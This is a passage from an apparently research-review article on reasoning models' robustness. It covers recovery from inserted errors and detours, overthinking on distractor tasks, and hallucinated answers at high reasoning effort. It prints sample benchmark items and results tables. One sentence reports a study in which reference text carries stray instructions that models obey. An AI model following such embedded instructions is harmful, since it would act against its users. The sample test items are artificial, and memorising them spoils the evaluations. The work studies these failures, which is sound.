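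The unfamiliar steps also affected judgments of the final answer, even though anyone can check x = −6 without them by substituting it into the original equation. When a solution had a wrong step but a right final answer, GPT-OSS 20B recognized the answer as right in 97% of the usual solutions and 68% of the altered ones. Accuracy in locating the first error was even lower, at 14% to 24% across all altered solutions.

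A model checking its own trace usually sees steps in a form it would choose itself, so its false rejection rate is probably much lower than in this test. False rejection is more likely when a problem requires an unusual method. With extra training, GPT-OSS 20B accepted 95% of the valid altered solutions, but it also accepted 43% of solutions with a wrong step and a right final answer, up from 28%.

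### Evidence of an internal critique ability

Models sometimes correct an error without mentioning it. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into traces for grade-school problems. In 55% to 78% of cases, three models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs finished the trace with a wrong conclusion but then gave the right final answer. They corrected the error openly in fewer than 6% of cases.

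One explanation is that the model ignores the trace and solves the problem again while writing the answer. The effect persisted when Phan and colleagues hid the question, which counts against this explanation. However, a trace may contain enough of the question's numbers for the model to solve the problem anyway.

Phan and colleagues found stronger evidence in the models' internal activity. They averaged the activity during the final answer across runs that had recovered from an error, then subtracted the average for ordinary runs to get what they call a critique vector. Adding this vector to a model's activity while the model checked other written solutions for mistakes raised the share of flawed solutions it correctly judged by about 5% on one benchmark, and subtracting the vector lowered that share. So the vector affects error detection in general, not just recovery from inserted arithmetic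 errors. It had little effect on ordinary problem solving, with changes of −0.2 to +1.4 points on MATH-500 and at most two more problems solved out of 30 on AIME.

The ability also seems much weaker when the errors are the model's own. Phan and colleagues compared the conclusion of each trace with the final answer on ordinary grade-school problems, without inserted errors. If we treat the final answer as a check on the trace, we can convert their counts into the $a$ and $c$ of the first formula.

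| Model | Right at end of trace | Right in final answer | Right conclusions spoiled ($a$) | Wrong conclusions repaired ($c$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95.8% | 96.0% | 0.0% | 5% |
| R1-8B | 82.5% | 83.7% | 0.8% | 11% |
| R1-14B | 92.6% | 92.9% | 0.2% | 7% |
| R1-32B | 94.5% | 94.5% | 0.5% | 9% |

In their final answers, the models corrected at most about a tenth of their own wrong conclusions. For R1-32B, these corrections were offset by correct conclusions that it changed to wrong answers, even though $c$ was about 17 times as large as $a$. These rates are based on few problems, so the differences between models may not mean much.

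### Errors that a check is likely to repeat

An inserted error like 3 + 4 = 6 is easy to find because the line itself is false, but many natural errors involve no false equation. Hegde used a program to test every equation in Llama-2-7B-chat's failed traces and found no false equation in 67.1% of the traces. The model had often misread the question or carried out a bad plan correctly.

In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. Each equation is correct, but nothing in the problem calls for multiplying 16 by 3, and the right answer is $18. Hegde's detector, which looked for false equations, unused numbers and similar signs, flagged 12% of traces with a wrong plan and 18% of correct traces. The 67.1% figure comes from one weak model and may be quite different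 for current ones, but checking only the arithmetic will miss this kind of error in any model.

To catch a wrong plan, the model has to go back to the question, and whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. Rathva gives an example in which three models made the same invalid simplification and answered 196 instead of 756. QwQ-32B checked another model's answer of 196 and approved it.

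Shared errors also make repeated checks less useful. Suppose a model has 40 wrong answers. Half come from random slips that it repeats 10% of the time when it reworks the problem, and half from misreadings that it repeats 95% of the time. If it fixes every error it doesn't repeat, the first check repairs 18 slips and one misreading, or 48% of the wrong answers. Of the 21 that remain, 19 are misreadings, so a second check repairs only about 13%. The repair rate $c$ falls because most of the slips are gone, so a formula that keeps it constant would overestimate how many errors further checks repair.

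If this is right, checking should help most on problems that a model solves on some runs and fails on others. *Catch It Where It Happens* (2026) tested a method that checks for errors while a model is still reasoning. The paper grouped problems by how often the model solved them in four unchecked runs, then measured the effect of checking on a fifth run. Qwen3-30B gained most on the problems it solved inconsistently. Checking made little difference on problems it already solved reliably, where few errors were left to fix, and gains also tended to be smaller on problems it rarely solved.

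## Recovery from errors and noise inserted into a trace

To measure trace robustness, researchers usually take a correct trace and deliberately corrupt it, for example by changing 84 to 82 in the pens problem. The model has recovered if it still answers 69.

Inserting errors into a trace lets researchers choose what goes wrong and where. It probably also makes recovery easier than in ordinary use, because the model has already solved the problem once and the error isn't one it was inclined to make.

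### Counting recoveries

A model can reach different answers from the same altered trace, so *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) samples eight continuations from each altered trace and counts the correct answers. Recovery can be measured as at least one correct answer, a majority (five or more) or all eight. Like pass@k and pass^k, these measures can give very different scores for the same model, as the table shows for independent continuations.

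| Chance that each continuation is correct | At least once | Majority | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 36% | 0.4% |
| 70% | over 99.9% | 81% | 6% |
| 90% | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 43% |
| 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 92% |

They focus on majority recovery because a few unlucky continuations don't affect it. For the same reason, a model that fails one continuation in ten can still score almost 100%.

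### Single bad steps and noise

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 olympiad mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems. They kept only problems that every model had solved. They cut each trace at the paragraph break nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and had the same model continue.

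| Type | Change |
|---|---|
| Harmless | Add a correct step written by another model |
| Harmless | Paraphrase the whole trace up to that point |
| Noise | Insert random characters into the last step |
| Noise | Replace the last step with a paragraph from Wikipedia |
| Misleading | Add a wrong step |
| Misleading | Add an invented mathematical fact |
| Misleading | Replace the last step with the start of reasoning about an unrelated topic |

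Majority recovery was nearly complete in most cases. Larger models generally recovered more often, and changes early in the trace did more damage than later ones. In one case, after a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery and the American Constitution was inserted into its trace, a 14-billion-parameter model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to the problem.

The strongest models also recovered from repeated errors. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B answered correctly in 99.8% of continuations after one wrong step and 99.1% after five, with a paragraph of its own reasoning between errors. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and the 1.5B version from 63.4% to 45.6%. In another test, models continued each other's altered traces, and recovery depended mostly on which model finished the trace. QwQ-32B had a majority recovery rate of at least 97% whichever model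 had written the beginning, while the 1.5B model stayed between 65% and 68%.

Some of the small model's failures may be unrelated to the changes, since a model that solved a problem once can fail on another run. Some of the supposedly wrong steps may also have been correct. In the paper's example, the task is to find a two-digit number that, with a 5 written in front of it, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The supposedly wrong step sets the new number equal to 500 plus the original, and to 12 less than nine times the original, which is correct. If the language model that wrote these steps often produced correct ones by mistake, the results overstate how well models recover from real errors.

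### Recovering without finding the error

The paper opens with a separate test in which models read a solution and find the first wrong step. The test uses BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of five tasks that earlier chat models did badly on.

| Model | Closing brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Sorting words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% | 62.3% | 35.0% |
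| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.6% | 17.5% | 88.2% | 72.8% | 16.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 66.7% | 66.9% | 90.3% | 94.6% | 53.2% |
| o3 | 88.7% | 82.7% | 91.0% | 92.0% | 64.3% |

GPT-4, which is not a reasoning model, had worked examples in its prompt, and the reasoning models had none. Even so, QwQ-32B and o3 beat GPT-4 on every task. The 7B model beat GPT-4 easily on arithmetic but did far worse than GPT-4 on logical deduction.

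That model could rarely locate errors in bracket or deduction problems, yet it recovered from a wrong step 94.2% of the time on the logic set, which includes both kinds. Recovery therefore may not require identifying the error. A model that ignores the line containing 82 and multiplies 7 by 12 again will reach 69 without identifying which line was wrong.

### Doubt and paraphrasing

Models often reacted to a change with a sentence such as "Wait, no, that's not quite right." Von Recum and colleagues had a language model judge whether each of the 20 sentences after a change expressed doubt about the earlier reasoning. In unaltered traces, 15.3% of sentences expressed such doubt. The share rose sharply after most changes, especially noise and misleading text, and returned to normal within about five sentences. The share was slightly higher in traces that ended in a correct answer.

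Paraphrasing had the opposite effect. The rewriting model turned hesitant, conversational reasoning into confident textbook prose, in which only 6.8% of sentences expressed doubt. The reasoning model then continued in the same style, expressing doubt in 7.6% of its sentences. On mathematics problems, this supposedly harmless change lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the other six changes.

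Von Recum and colleagues conclude that expressions of doubt help models recover and that paraphrasing does harm by suppressing those expressions. This mechanism is plausible because confident text makes a confident continuation more likely, and a model that stops writing "let me check" may also stop checking.

But other explanations are possible. Paraphrasing changed the whole trace up to the cut, while the other changes affected a single step. GPT-5.1 judged 93% of a sample of mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so about 7% may have lost or altered something important.

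They also tested the role of doubt by adding "Wait" after each change on the logic problems. For changes made 10% of the way into a trace, this raised majority recovery by 20.5 points after unrelated reasoning, but by only 3.0 points after a paraphrase and 0.9 after a wrong step. "Wait" mainly helped models return to the right problem. The small gain after a paraphrase is weak support for the idea that missing doubt caused the damage, though a single word may be too little to undo a paraphrase's effect.

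### What recovery costs

A model that recovers may write much more than it would have otherwise. The table shows the average change in trace length for four of the models, excluding the inserted text.

| Change | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B | Phi-4-reasoning-plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step | +14% | 0% | +8% | +404% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | −60% | −44% | +331% |
| Random characters | +111% | +34% | +6% | +502% |
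| Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +124% | +167% | +625% |
| Wrong step | +32% | +9% | +16% | +390% |
| Invented fact | +66% | +15% | +18% | +392% |
| Unrelated reasoning | +146% | +21% | +35% | +441% |

For most models, inserting an irrelevant paragraph lengthened the trace far more than inserting a wrong step. QwQ-32B's trace grew by only 16% after a wrong step but more than doubled after a Wikipedia paragraph. This matters for models that use search or other tools, since tool results can put irrelevant text in the middle of their reasoning.

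Phi-4-reasoning-plus is an exception. Its traces became about five times as long even when the change was a correct step, so most of the increase probably came from interrupting and restarting the model rather than from what was changed. Paraphrasing also lengthened its traces and those of Llama-Nemotron-8B, although the paper describes paraphrasing as shortening them. So the explanation that less doubt leads to less checking and shorter traces doesn't fit every model.

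### A wrong answer in the middle of a trace

Zhou, Rong and Lin tested whether a false claim of error would make their 1.5B model abandon a correct answer. They took 90 points in the model's MATH-500 traces where it answered correctly when forced to answer, and inserted a claim that it had made an error and that the correct answer was one that was in fact wrong. For 60 of these points, they used a wrong answer that the model had given to the same problem on other runs. For the other 30, they added one to the correct answer.

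When forced to answer straight after the hint, the model was correct in only 32.2% of cases and gave the hint's wrong answer in 64.4%. When allowed to continue, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time and the hinted one 5.0% of the time.

Continuing the same traces without the hint gave 94.4% correct answers. The hint therefore lowered accuracy by 0.8 points (95% interval −1.7 to 3.6), and most of the remaining failures would have happened anyway. A vaguer hint that the answer was wrong, with no alternative suggested, had little effect even on forced answers, 91.7% of which were still correct.

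The false hint did almost no harm unless the reasoning stopped immediately after it. The models that Phan and colleagues tested often corrected an inserted error while writing their final answer, but Zhou, Rong and Lin limited forced answers to 48 tokens, which left little room for such corrections. Their test was fairly easy in other ways, because the correct working was still in the trace above the hint, and the hint's mention of an error and a recheck may have prompted the model to look again.

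### Errors in supplied work

Models can be much easier to mislead when the faulty reasoning comes in the prompt. Cui, Hooi and colleagues (*Process or Result?*, 2025) took correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 and changed digits in the calculated results without changing the steps leading to them. They then gave a model the question and the altered trace, presented as the model's own previous thought.

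One problem was 38,697,082 × 4,133,991, which equals 159,973,388,714,262. The altered trace had a 9 in place of the last 8 in the result. DeepSeek-R1 redid the multiplication correctly up to the final addition, then wrote the altered result, even though its own numbers didn't add up to it. Cui and colleagues call this "compromising thought".

On word problems with one changed digit, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi k1.5 and Doubao adopted the wrong result every time they gave an answer, while o3-mini never did. This evidence is very thin, because there were only six problems and DeepSeek-R1 stopped without answering three of them. Telling DeepSeek-R1 that the previous thought was wrong and should be ignored prevented one of its three errors, while starting its reply with a statement that the earlier thinking was incorrect prevented all three.

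DeepSeek-R1 seems to have accepted the supplied result with little checking, which may explain why the models differed. On the three problems it answered, it reasoned for much less time with the altered trace than when it solved them from scratch, whereas o3-mini took longer. Models were more likely to notice the alteration when more digits were changed, probably because the result then looked less plausible.

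*Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested 13 models on grade-school word problems. Each model received the first steps of the dataset's own solution, either intact or altered, and had to finish it. The test used 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration.

| Change | Average accuracy, intact | Average accuracy, altered |
|---|---|---|
| False calculation | 96.4% | 78.4% |
| Result in different units | 94.8% | 86.2% |
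| False claim attributed to the problem's author | 96.4% | 93.5% |
| Missing steps | 95.2% | 93.0% |
| Irrelevant extra steps | 97.8% | 97.4% |

False calculations mainly hurt small models. Ministral 3B's score fell from 80% to 22% and Gemma 3 4B's from 95% to 39%. GPT-5.2 fell from 99% to 92%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each scored one point higher with the error than without it. When a solution contained the error 42 + 14 = 54, GPT-4o-mini halved the 54 and answered 27 instead of 28.

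Several of the worst performers, including GPT-4o-mini, are ordinary chat models that weren't trained to produce long self-checking traces, so their results don't show that reasoning models are fragile. The figures for units are also doubtful. The altered steps were mathematically valid and many questions didn't specify a unit, so a model that answers 10,800 seconds instead of 180 minutes may not have made a mistake.

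### Reasoning about a different problem

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (Li and Goyal, 2025) most seriously challenges the view that models recover almost completely, because Li and Goyal altered the traces of reasoning models directly, much as von Recum and colleagues did. They cut a model's correct trace, added "Wait. Let me think", and pasted in the first 20% of the trace the same model had written for a different problem. If that second trace was 5,000 tokens long, the model would have to notice that 1,000 tokens of competent reasoning were about the wrong problem.

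Across 15 open-weight models, average recovery, measured as the share of continuations that ended correctly, was 74.9% on mathematics and 59.1% on coding. Every model had solved each problem on all eight attempts, so the difficulty of the problems does not explain the failures. Von Recum and colleagues also tested five of these models, which allows a direct comparison.

| Model | One wrong step, 30% into the trace (logic) | Other problem's reasoning, at the start (math) | Same, 20% in | Same, 40% in |
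|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 44.0% | 66.0% | 64.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 94.2% | 48.5% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 65.5% | 81.5% | 84.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 98.9% | 21.0% | 70.5% | 78.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 53.0% | 79.5% | 86.5% |

For the four larger models, the long detour did much more harm than the wrong step, especially at the start of the trace. The subjects differ, but von Recum and colleagues found similar patterns in logic and mathematics, so the kind of corruption probably explains most of the gap. A wrong step leaves the model working on the right problem, and the next calculation may expose the error. A passage from another trace can be correct and still lead to the wrong answer, so the model has to go back to the question to recover, as it does to catch a wrong plan.

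Von Recum and colleagues' results support this explanation. Adding "Wait" after one unrelated sentence, 10% into a logic trace, raised majority recovery by 20.5 percentage points. Recovery without "Wait" must therefore have been below 80%, so a single sentence can derail a model if it changes the subject early enough.

The length of the inserted text seems to matter less when the text is on a different subject. Li and Goyal repeated the test with 40% of the other trace instead of 20%, on a harder set of problems chosen separately for each model. Across the four insertion points used in both versions, average recovery fell only from 51.4% to 47.5%.

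The start of a trace is a weak point because the model has not yet restated the question. When Li and Goyal kept the first paragraph of the original trace, recovery from a detour at the start rose from 21.0% to 74.5% for R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, but only from 53.0% to 64.5% for QwQ-32B. The passages inserted in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) contained none of the model's own reasoning, and Li and Goyal report that models in that study also tended to follow them.

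Recovery rates in Li and Goyal's results depend heavily on which problems are chosen. In the set chosen for QwQ-32B, the model recovered on 69.4% of the problems it always solved, but on 35.0% of those it had solved once in eight attempts. A model that usually fails a problem will often fail it after a detour too, even if it returns to the right question, so low scores on hard problems partly reflect problem-solving ability.

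### Similar scores, different recovery

Models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in how well they recover. AM-Thinking-32B had the highest average on Li and Goyal's mathematics tests, 82.6%, but recovered from only 33.4% of detours. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 59.9% and recovered from 98.4%. Qwen3-32B also recovered less often than Qwen3-1.7B. Von Recum and colleagues found the opposite effect of size, so larger models may be better at repairing a bad step without being better at leaving a coherent but irrelevant line of reasoning.

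Training seems to explain part of the difference. Li and Goyal trained small models on correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. The three groups scored similarly on benchmarks, but the models trained on AM-Thinking's traces recovered less often. The traces were all correct, so something other than wrong answers must have caused this weakness, perhaps the style of the reasoning.

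Reinforcement learning with ordinary mathematics problems then raised recovery by 15 to 29 points, enough to close the gap. Li and Goyal suggest that this training helps because a model encounters its own failed attempts and earns a reward when it recovers from them. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) consider this too indirect and train models on corrupted traces instead.

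None of these tests includes the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models. These models' traces are hidden, but outside researchers could still paste a faulty solution into the prompt, as Aravindan and Kejriwal did with GPT-5.2.

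## Irrelevant details, familiar framings and missing knowledge

The question itself can also mislead a model. It may include an irrelevant number, resemble a famous puzzle, ask for a fact the model never learned, or omit information the model needs. Each of these gives the model a bad cue before it has made any mistake, and a longer trace gives it more chances to act on that cue.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks around such cues and tested nine models on them. They varied the amount of reasoning in two ways, and the two often gave different results.

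In the controlled design, the researchers told the model its reasoning budget, up to 16,384 tokens, and instructed it to use every token. For a budget of zero, they switched reasoning off. OpenAI's models didn't allow that, so they ran those models at low, medium and high effort. Larger budgets produced longer traces, though not in proportion. In the natural design, they set no budget. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and calculated accuracy for each rank.

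Both kinds of curve include every question at every point, so neither can fall because harder questions are concentrated among the longer traces. But only the controlled design assigns a budget, so in the natural design, as in Marjanović and colleagues' comparisons, a trace may be long because the reasoning has already gone wrong.

### Counting two pieces of fruit

The simplest task asks a model to count two things. A forum summary by Benton, Perez and aryopg (2025), also titled *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, gives an example. You have an apple and an orange, and a friend gives you a riddle in which there is a 61% probability that they are a Red Delicious and a navel orange. The model must say how many fruits you have. Gema and colleagues wrote 2,500 such questions, all with the answer 2 and each with one to five mathematical distractors.

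Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% in both designs as its traces grew. With five distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest, but only in the natural design. OpenAI's o3 stayed close to perfect in both designs.

One trace shows how Opus 4 can reach the correct answer and then abandon it. The question mentioned a board game and a video game, probabilities of 13% and 61%, and a friend who thought the total was probably even and no more than 38. With reasoning off, Opus 4 correctly answered 2. With the largest reasoning budget, it reached 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages, which it suspected were a clue. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, which is even and below 38.

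When the distractors were snippets of Python code, Opus 4's score fell to about 80% in the controlled design. o3 improved with more reasoning on these questions but still scored lower than Opus 4 did after its decline. Improving with more reasoning therefore doesn't mean that a model handles distractors well.

A distractor also has to look usable to lower accuracy much. When Gema and colleagues used remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases and the tendency of language models to agree with users as distractors, accuracy dropped by at most about two points. Accuracy also stayed flat on GSM-IC, a set of grade-school problems with irrelevant sentences added. The distractors in GSM-IC are simple facts, whereas those in the counting task look like harder mathematics than the question.

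### Questions that resemble famous puzzles

Gema and colleagues suspected that models respond to a question as if it were hard when it is worded like a hard problem. To test this, they wrote 812 trivial questions in the style of well-known paradoxes. One question describes a room of people with a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, but the model only has to give the number of rooms, which is one.

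In the controlled design, Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 got worse on these questions as they reasoned longer. They often began their traces by naming the paradox and then tried to apply its standard solution.

Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy here, most of all for o3. Gema and colleagues suggest that the extra text hides the resemblance to the paradox, so the model responds to the actual question. This is plausible, but o3's traces are hidden, so outside researchers can't check whether it recognized the paradox less often. The distractors might also have helped in another way, such as by making the question look like a trick.

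### Predicting a student's grade

The third task uses real survey data instead of riddles. The model receives how many hours a day a student spends studying, sleeping, socializing and so on, along with the student's stress level and gender, and predicts a grade between 0 and 10. Study time is by far the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the true grades.

One student studied for 6.2 hours a day, slept for 6.4, had 9 hours of physical activity, and earned a grade of 7.3. Opus 4 predicted 7.2 with no reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens, and 5 with a budget of 16,384. In its longest trace, it inferred that so much exercise and so little sleep would exhaust the student. In every record the paper prints, the five daily activities add up to exactly 24 hours, so "physical activity" is probably just the time left over from the other four. If so, the model used its extra reasoning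 to explain an artifact of the survey.

Across 500 students, Opus 4's predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress as the reasoning budget grew. In the controlled design, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also got worse, but Qwen3-32B got better. Most results in the natural design were flat or noisy. The clearest declines came from the controlled design, so they probably didn't appear only because bad runs tend to be long.

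When the prompt included 8 or 16 other students with their grades, every model made smaller errors, and longer reasoning no longer made the predictions worse, except for o3-mini. The examples helped because, as the traces show, the model looks for the most similar student in the list and predicts a grade close to that one, so it relies less on its own assumptions about what affects grades.

This works only if the examples are relevant. In a version of the data with several distinct groups of students, the typical error was 0.2 to 0.25 grade points when the examples came from the same group as the test student, and 1.2 to 1.5 when they came from a different one. More reasoning didn't reduce either error.

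### Logic grids, and whether length is the cause

The last task consists of 200 logic-grid puzzles, in which a model uses dozens of clues to work out, for instance, which of eight people in a row plays tennis. The two designs gave very different results on these puzzles. The table compares these results with those for counting with mathematical distractors.

| Model | Counting, budget set | Counting, ranked by length | Logic grids, budget set | Logic grids, ranked by length |
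|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Fell | Fell | Rose | Fell |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Fell | Fell | Rose unevenly | Fell |
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell | Fell | Rose unevenly | Fell |
| o3-mini | Flat | Flat | Rose | Fell |
| o4-mini | Rose | Fell | Noisy | Fell |
| o3 | Flat | Flat | Noisy | Fell |
| Qwen3-32B | Rose | Fell | Noisy | Fell |
| QwQ-32B | Rose | Fell | Noisy | Fell |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Noisy | Fell | Flat to noisy | Fell |

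When the researchers ranked responses by length, all nine models did worse on the logic grids in their longer traces. When they set the budget, four models improved and the rest showed no clear trend. (The paper is inconsistent about DeepSeek-R1, whose controlled results it describes as a pronounced decline in one place and as flat to noisy in another.)

Gema and colleagues conclude that models overthink more when they choose how long to reason. A simpler explanation is that an early false deduction leads to contradictions, and trying to resolve them makes the trace long. This fits the traces, in which the shortest responses work through the clues in order, while the longest ones test one hypothesis after another.

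Ranking can produce a very steep curve in this way even if length does no harm. Suppose each response to a question has a 50% chance of chasing a distractor, and the responses that do are always wrong and longer than the others, which are right. The shortest of five responses is then wrong only if all five chased the distractor, so it is right 97% of the time. The longest is right only if none did, which happens 3% of the time. Real traces don't sort this neatly, but the example shows that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy could have fallen from 70% to 30% without length doing any harm. Its accuracy didn't fall like this when the researchers set the budget.

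The evidence against the Claude models is much stronger, because their accuracy on the counting task fell when the researchers assigned the budget. But an order to use thousands of tokens on a trivial question may itself suggest that the question is hard. Gema and colleagues partly addressed this with a third design, in which they gave the model a budget but told it that it didn't need to use it all. The Claude models still got worse with mathematical distractors, and Opus 4's drop with Python code was smaller. The order to use every token therefore isn't the whole explanation, although even an optional budget of 16,384 tokens may suggest that counting two pieces of fruit is hard.

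### Tasks where more reasoning did no harm

Gema and colleagues designed these tasks to make long reasoning fail, so the number of declines is weak evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary use. On three standard sets of arithmetic word problems, including GSM8K, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 barely changed with the reasoning budget. These models wrote fewer than 1,000 tokens even with large budgets, so the result doesn't conflict with Ghosal and colleagues' finding that a small model's accuracy on GSM8K collapsed when they forced it to write far more.

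They also tested models on nine tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that collected tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. Longer reasoning mostly left accuracy unchanged or improved it. One task redefines a familiar symbol, for instance by setting π to 462, and the model has to use the new value. Claude Sonnet 4 got better at this with more reasoning, so a trace can also help a model avoid defaulting to a familiar meaning when it is wrong.

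### Later tests with distracting documents

The closest later test is *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026), which added distractors to 11 existing benchmarks. The distractors were random documents, random chat histories, or "hard negatives", which are passages written to look relevant to the question without helping to answer it. The seven models it tested all date from 2025, so the results don't show how the GPT-6 or Claude Fable models would do.

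With hard negatives, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell from 77.8 to 48.0. The size of the drop depended heavily on the task. Its score on MultihopRAG, which requires combining facts from several documents, fell from 84% to 33%, but its score on AIME 2025 fell only from 87.7% to 83.2%. An irrelevant passage is much easier to mistake for evidence in a question about documents than in a competition mathematics problem.

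The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, overstates the typical damage. That drop was for a small DeepSeek model, and Lee and colleagues averaged scores with the harmonic mean, which depends most on the lowest score. This model's score on one tool-use test fell from 10.2% to 0.8%. An ordinary average of the same 11 scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a drop of 45%.

Lee and colleagues also report that accuracy declined with longer reasoning when distractors were present. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more tokens the models wrote and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not produce longer outputs, so the length of the added text doesn't explain the longer traces. But a distractor that resembles the question could separately lengthen the trace and cause the wrong answer, so this result doesn't show that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy. Lee and colleagues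 then ran Qwen3-4B-Thinking on Gema and colleagues' counting questions and found that it gave far more attention to the distractors in runs that ended in a wrong answer.

Whether reasoning helps may also depend on the model. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests models on reference text containing stray instructions that they should treat as part of the text and not obey. Enabling reasoning consistently made Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters worse at this, but tended to help larger mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token.

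### Facts the model doesn't know

More reasoning is unlikely to help much when a question asks for an obscure fact, but it can change whether the model answers. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, tested 14 models without search access on three sets of factual questions. They told most of the models to answer only if sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". A separate model graded each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

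Accuracy mostly stayed flat. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost no change in accuracy. False answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share answered falsely rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, more than 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b.

The reason is that these models attempted more questions. Suppose a model at low effort answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 10 right, and at high effort answers 60 and gets 11 right. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would show an improvement of one percentage point, even though the number of false answers rose from 20 to 49.

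For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA came on questions it had declined to answer at low effort. Some of this imbalance is to be expected, because a new false answer can replace only a correct answer or an abstention, and a small model gets few of these questions right to begin with.

In one case, gpt-oss-20b considered a few possibilities at low effort and declined to answer. At high effort, it suggested that the event was "maybe in 2005", referred to a CV and a list of names that it had no way of looking up, and then wrote that it was fairly sure of 2005, which was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias, because the model invented support for its first guess.

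They also found that the wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces at low effort and 17% at high effort, which they describe as appearing earlier. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so on average the wrong answer seems to have first appeared about three times as many tokens into the trace. This fits a model searching for longer before it has a candidate answer, then generating support for it through most of the trace.

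Some increases have a different cause. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes abstained because it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning, but with 512 it finished and gave a wrong answer. Two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, instead gave fewer false answers when they reasoned for longer, mainly because they abstained more often. Sampling 15 traces and taking a majority vote had a similar effect on all five models that Zhao and colleagues tried it on.

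### Why computation can't supply a missing fact

Zhao and colleagues give a mathematical reason for the flat accuracy. Let $A$ be the correct answer to a question $c$, $\hat{p}$ the trained model, and $\hat{R}$ the response after any amount of reasoning or sampling. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. Since the response comes entirely from the model, it can't contain more information about the answer than the model does:

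$$I(A; \hat{R} \mid c) \le I(A; \hat{p} \mid c)$$

If there are $m$ equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into a minimum error rate:

$$\Pr[\hat{R} \ne A \mid c] \ge 1 - \frac{I(A; \hat{p} \mid c) + \log 2}{\log m}$$

For example, suppose the question asks for a stranger's birthday and the model learned nothing about it in training. Then $I = 0$ and $m = 365$, and the formula gives an error rate of at least 88%. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but it holds however long the model reasons.

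The theorem doesn't apply to facts that the model has stored but hasn't yet retrieved or combined. For example, a model may know when Picasso died and when each Pink Floyd album came out, but still need a trace to work out which album came out in the year he died. On FRAMES, which includes this question, GPT-5 scored 14.6% with minimal reasoning and 64.9% at low effort. On SimpleQA, the same change raised its accuracy from 20.1% to 41.4% and reduced its false answers from 24.5% to 14.9%. Some reasoning therefore helps recall a great deal, but the gains then level off.

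Search also changes the effect of more reasoning, because it lets the model bring in new information. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini 200 questions about facts that are hard to find. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut the share of false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens did not improve accuracy, and the share of false answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

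### Questions with no answer

Suppose the pens problem leaves out how many pens are in each box. Mara buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pens, and the question is how many pens she has left. A good response points out the missing number. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed a necessary number from each of 582 GSM8K problems. The first two models in the table are ordinary chat models, and the others are reasoning models.

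| Model | Tokens, complete problem | Tokens, number missing | Abstained when number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 246 | 219 | 44.0% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% |
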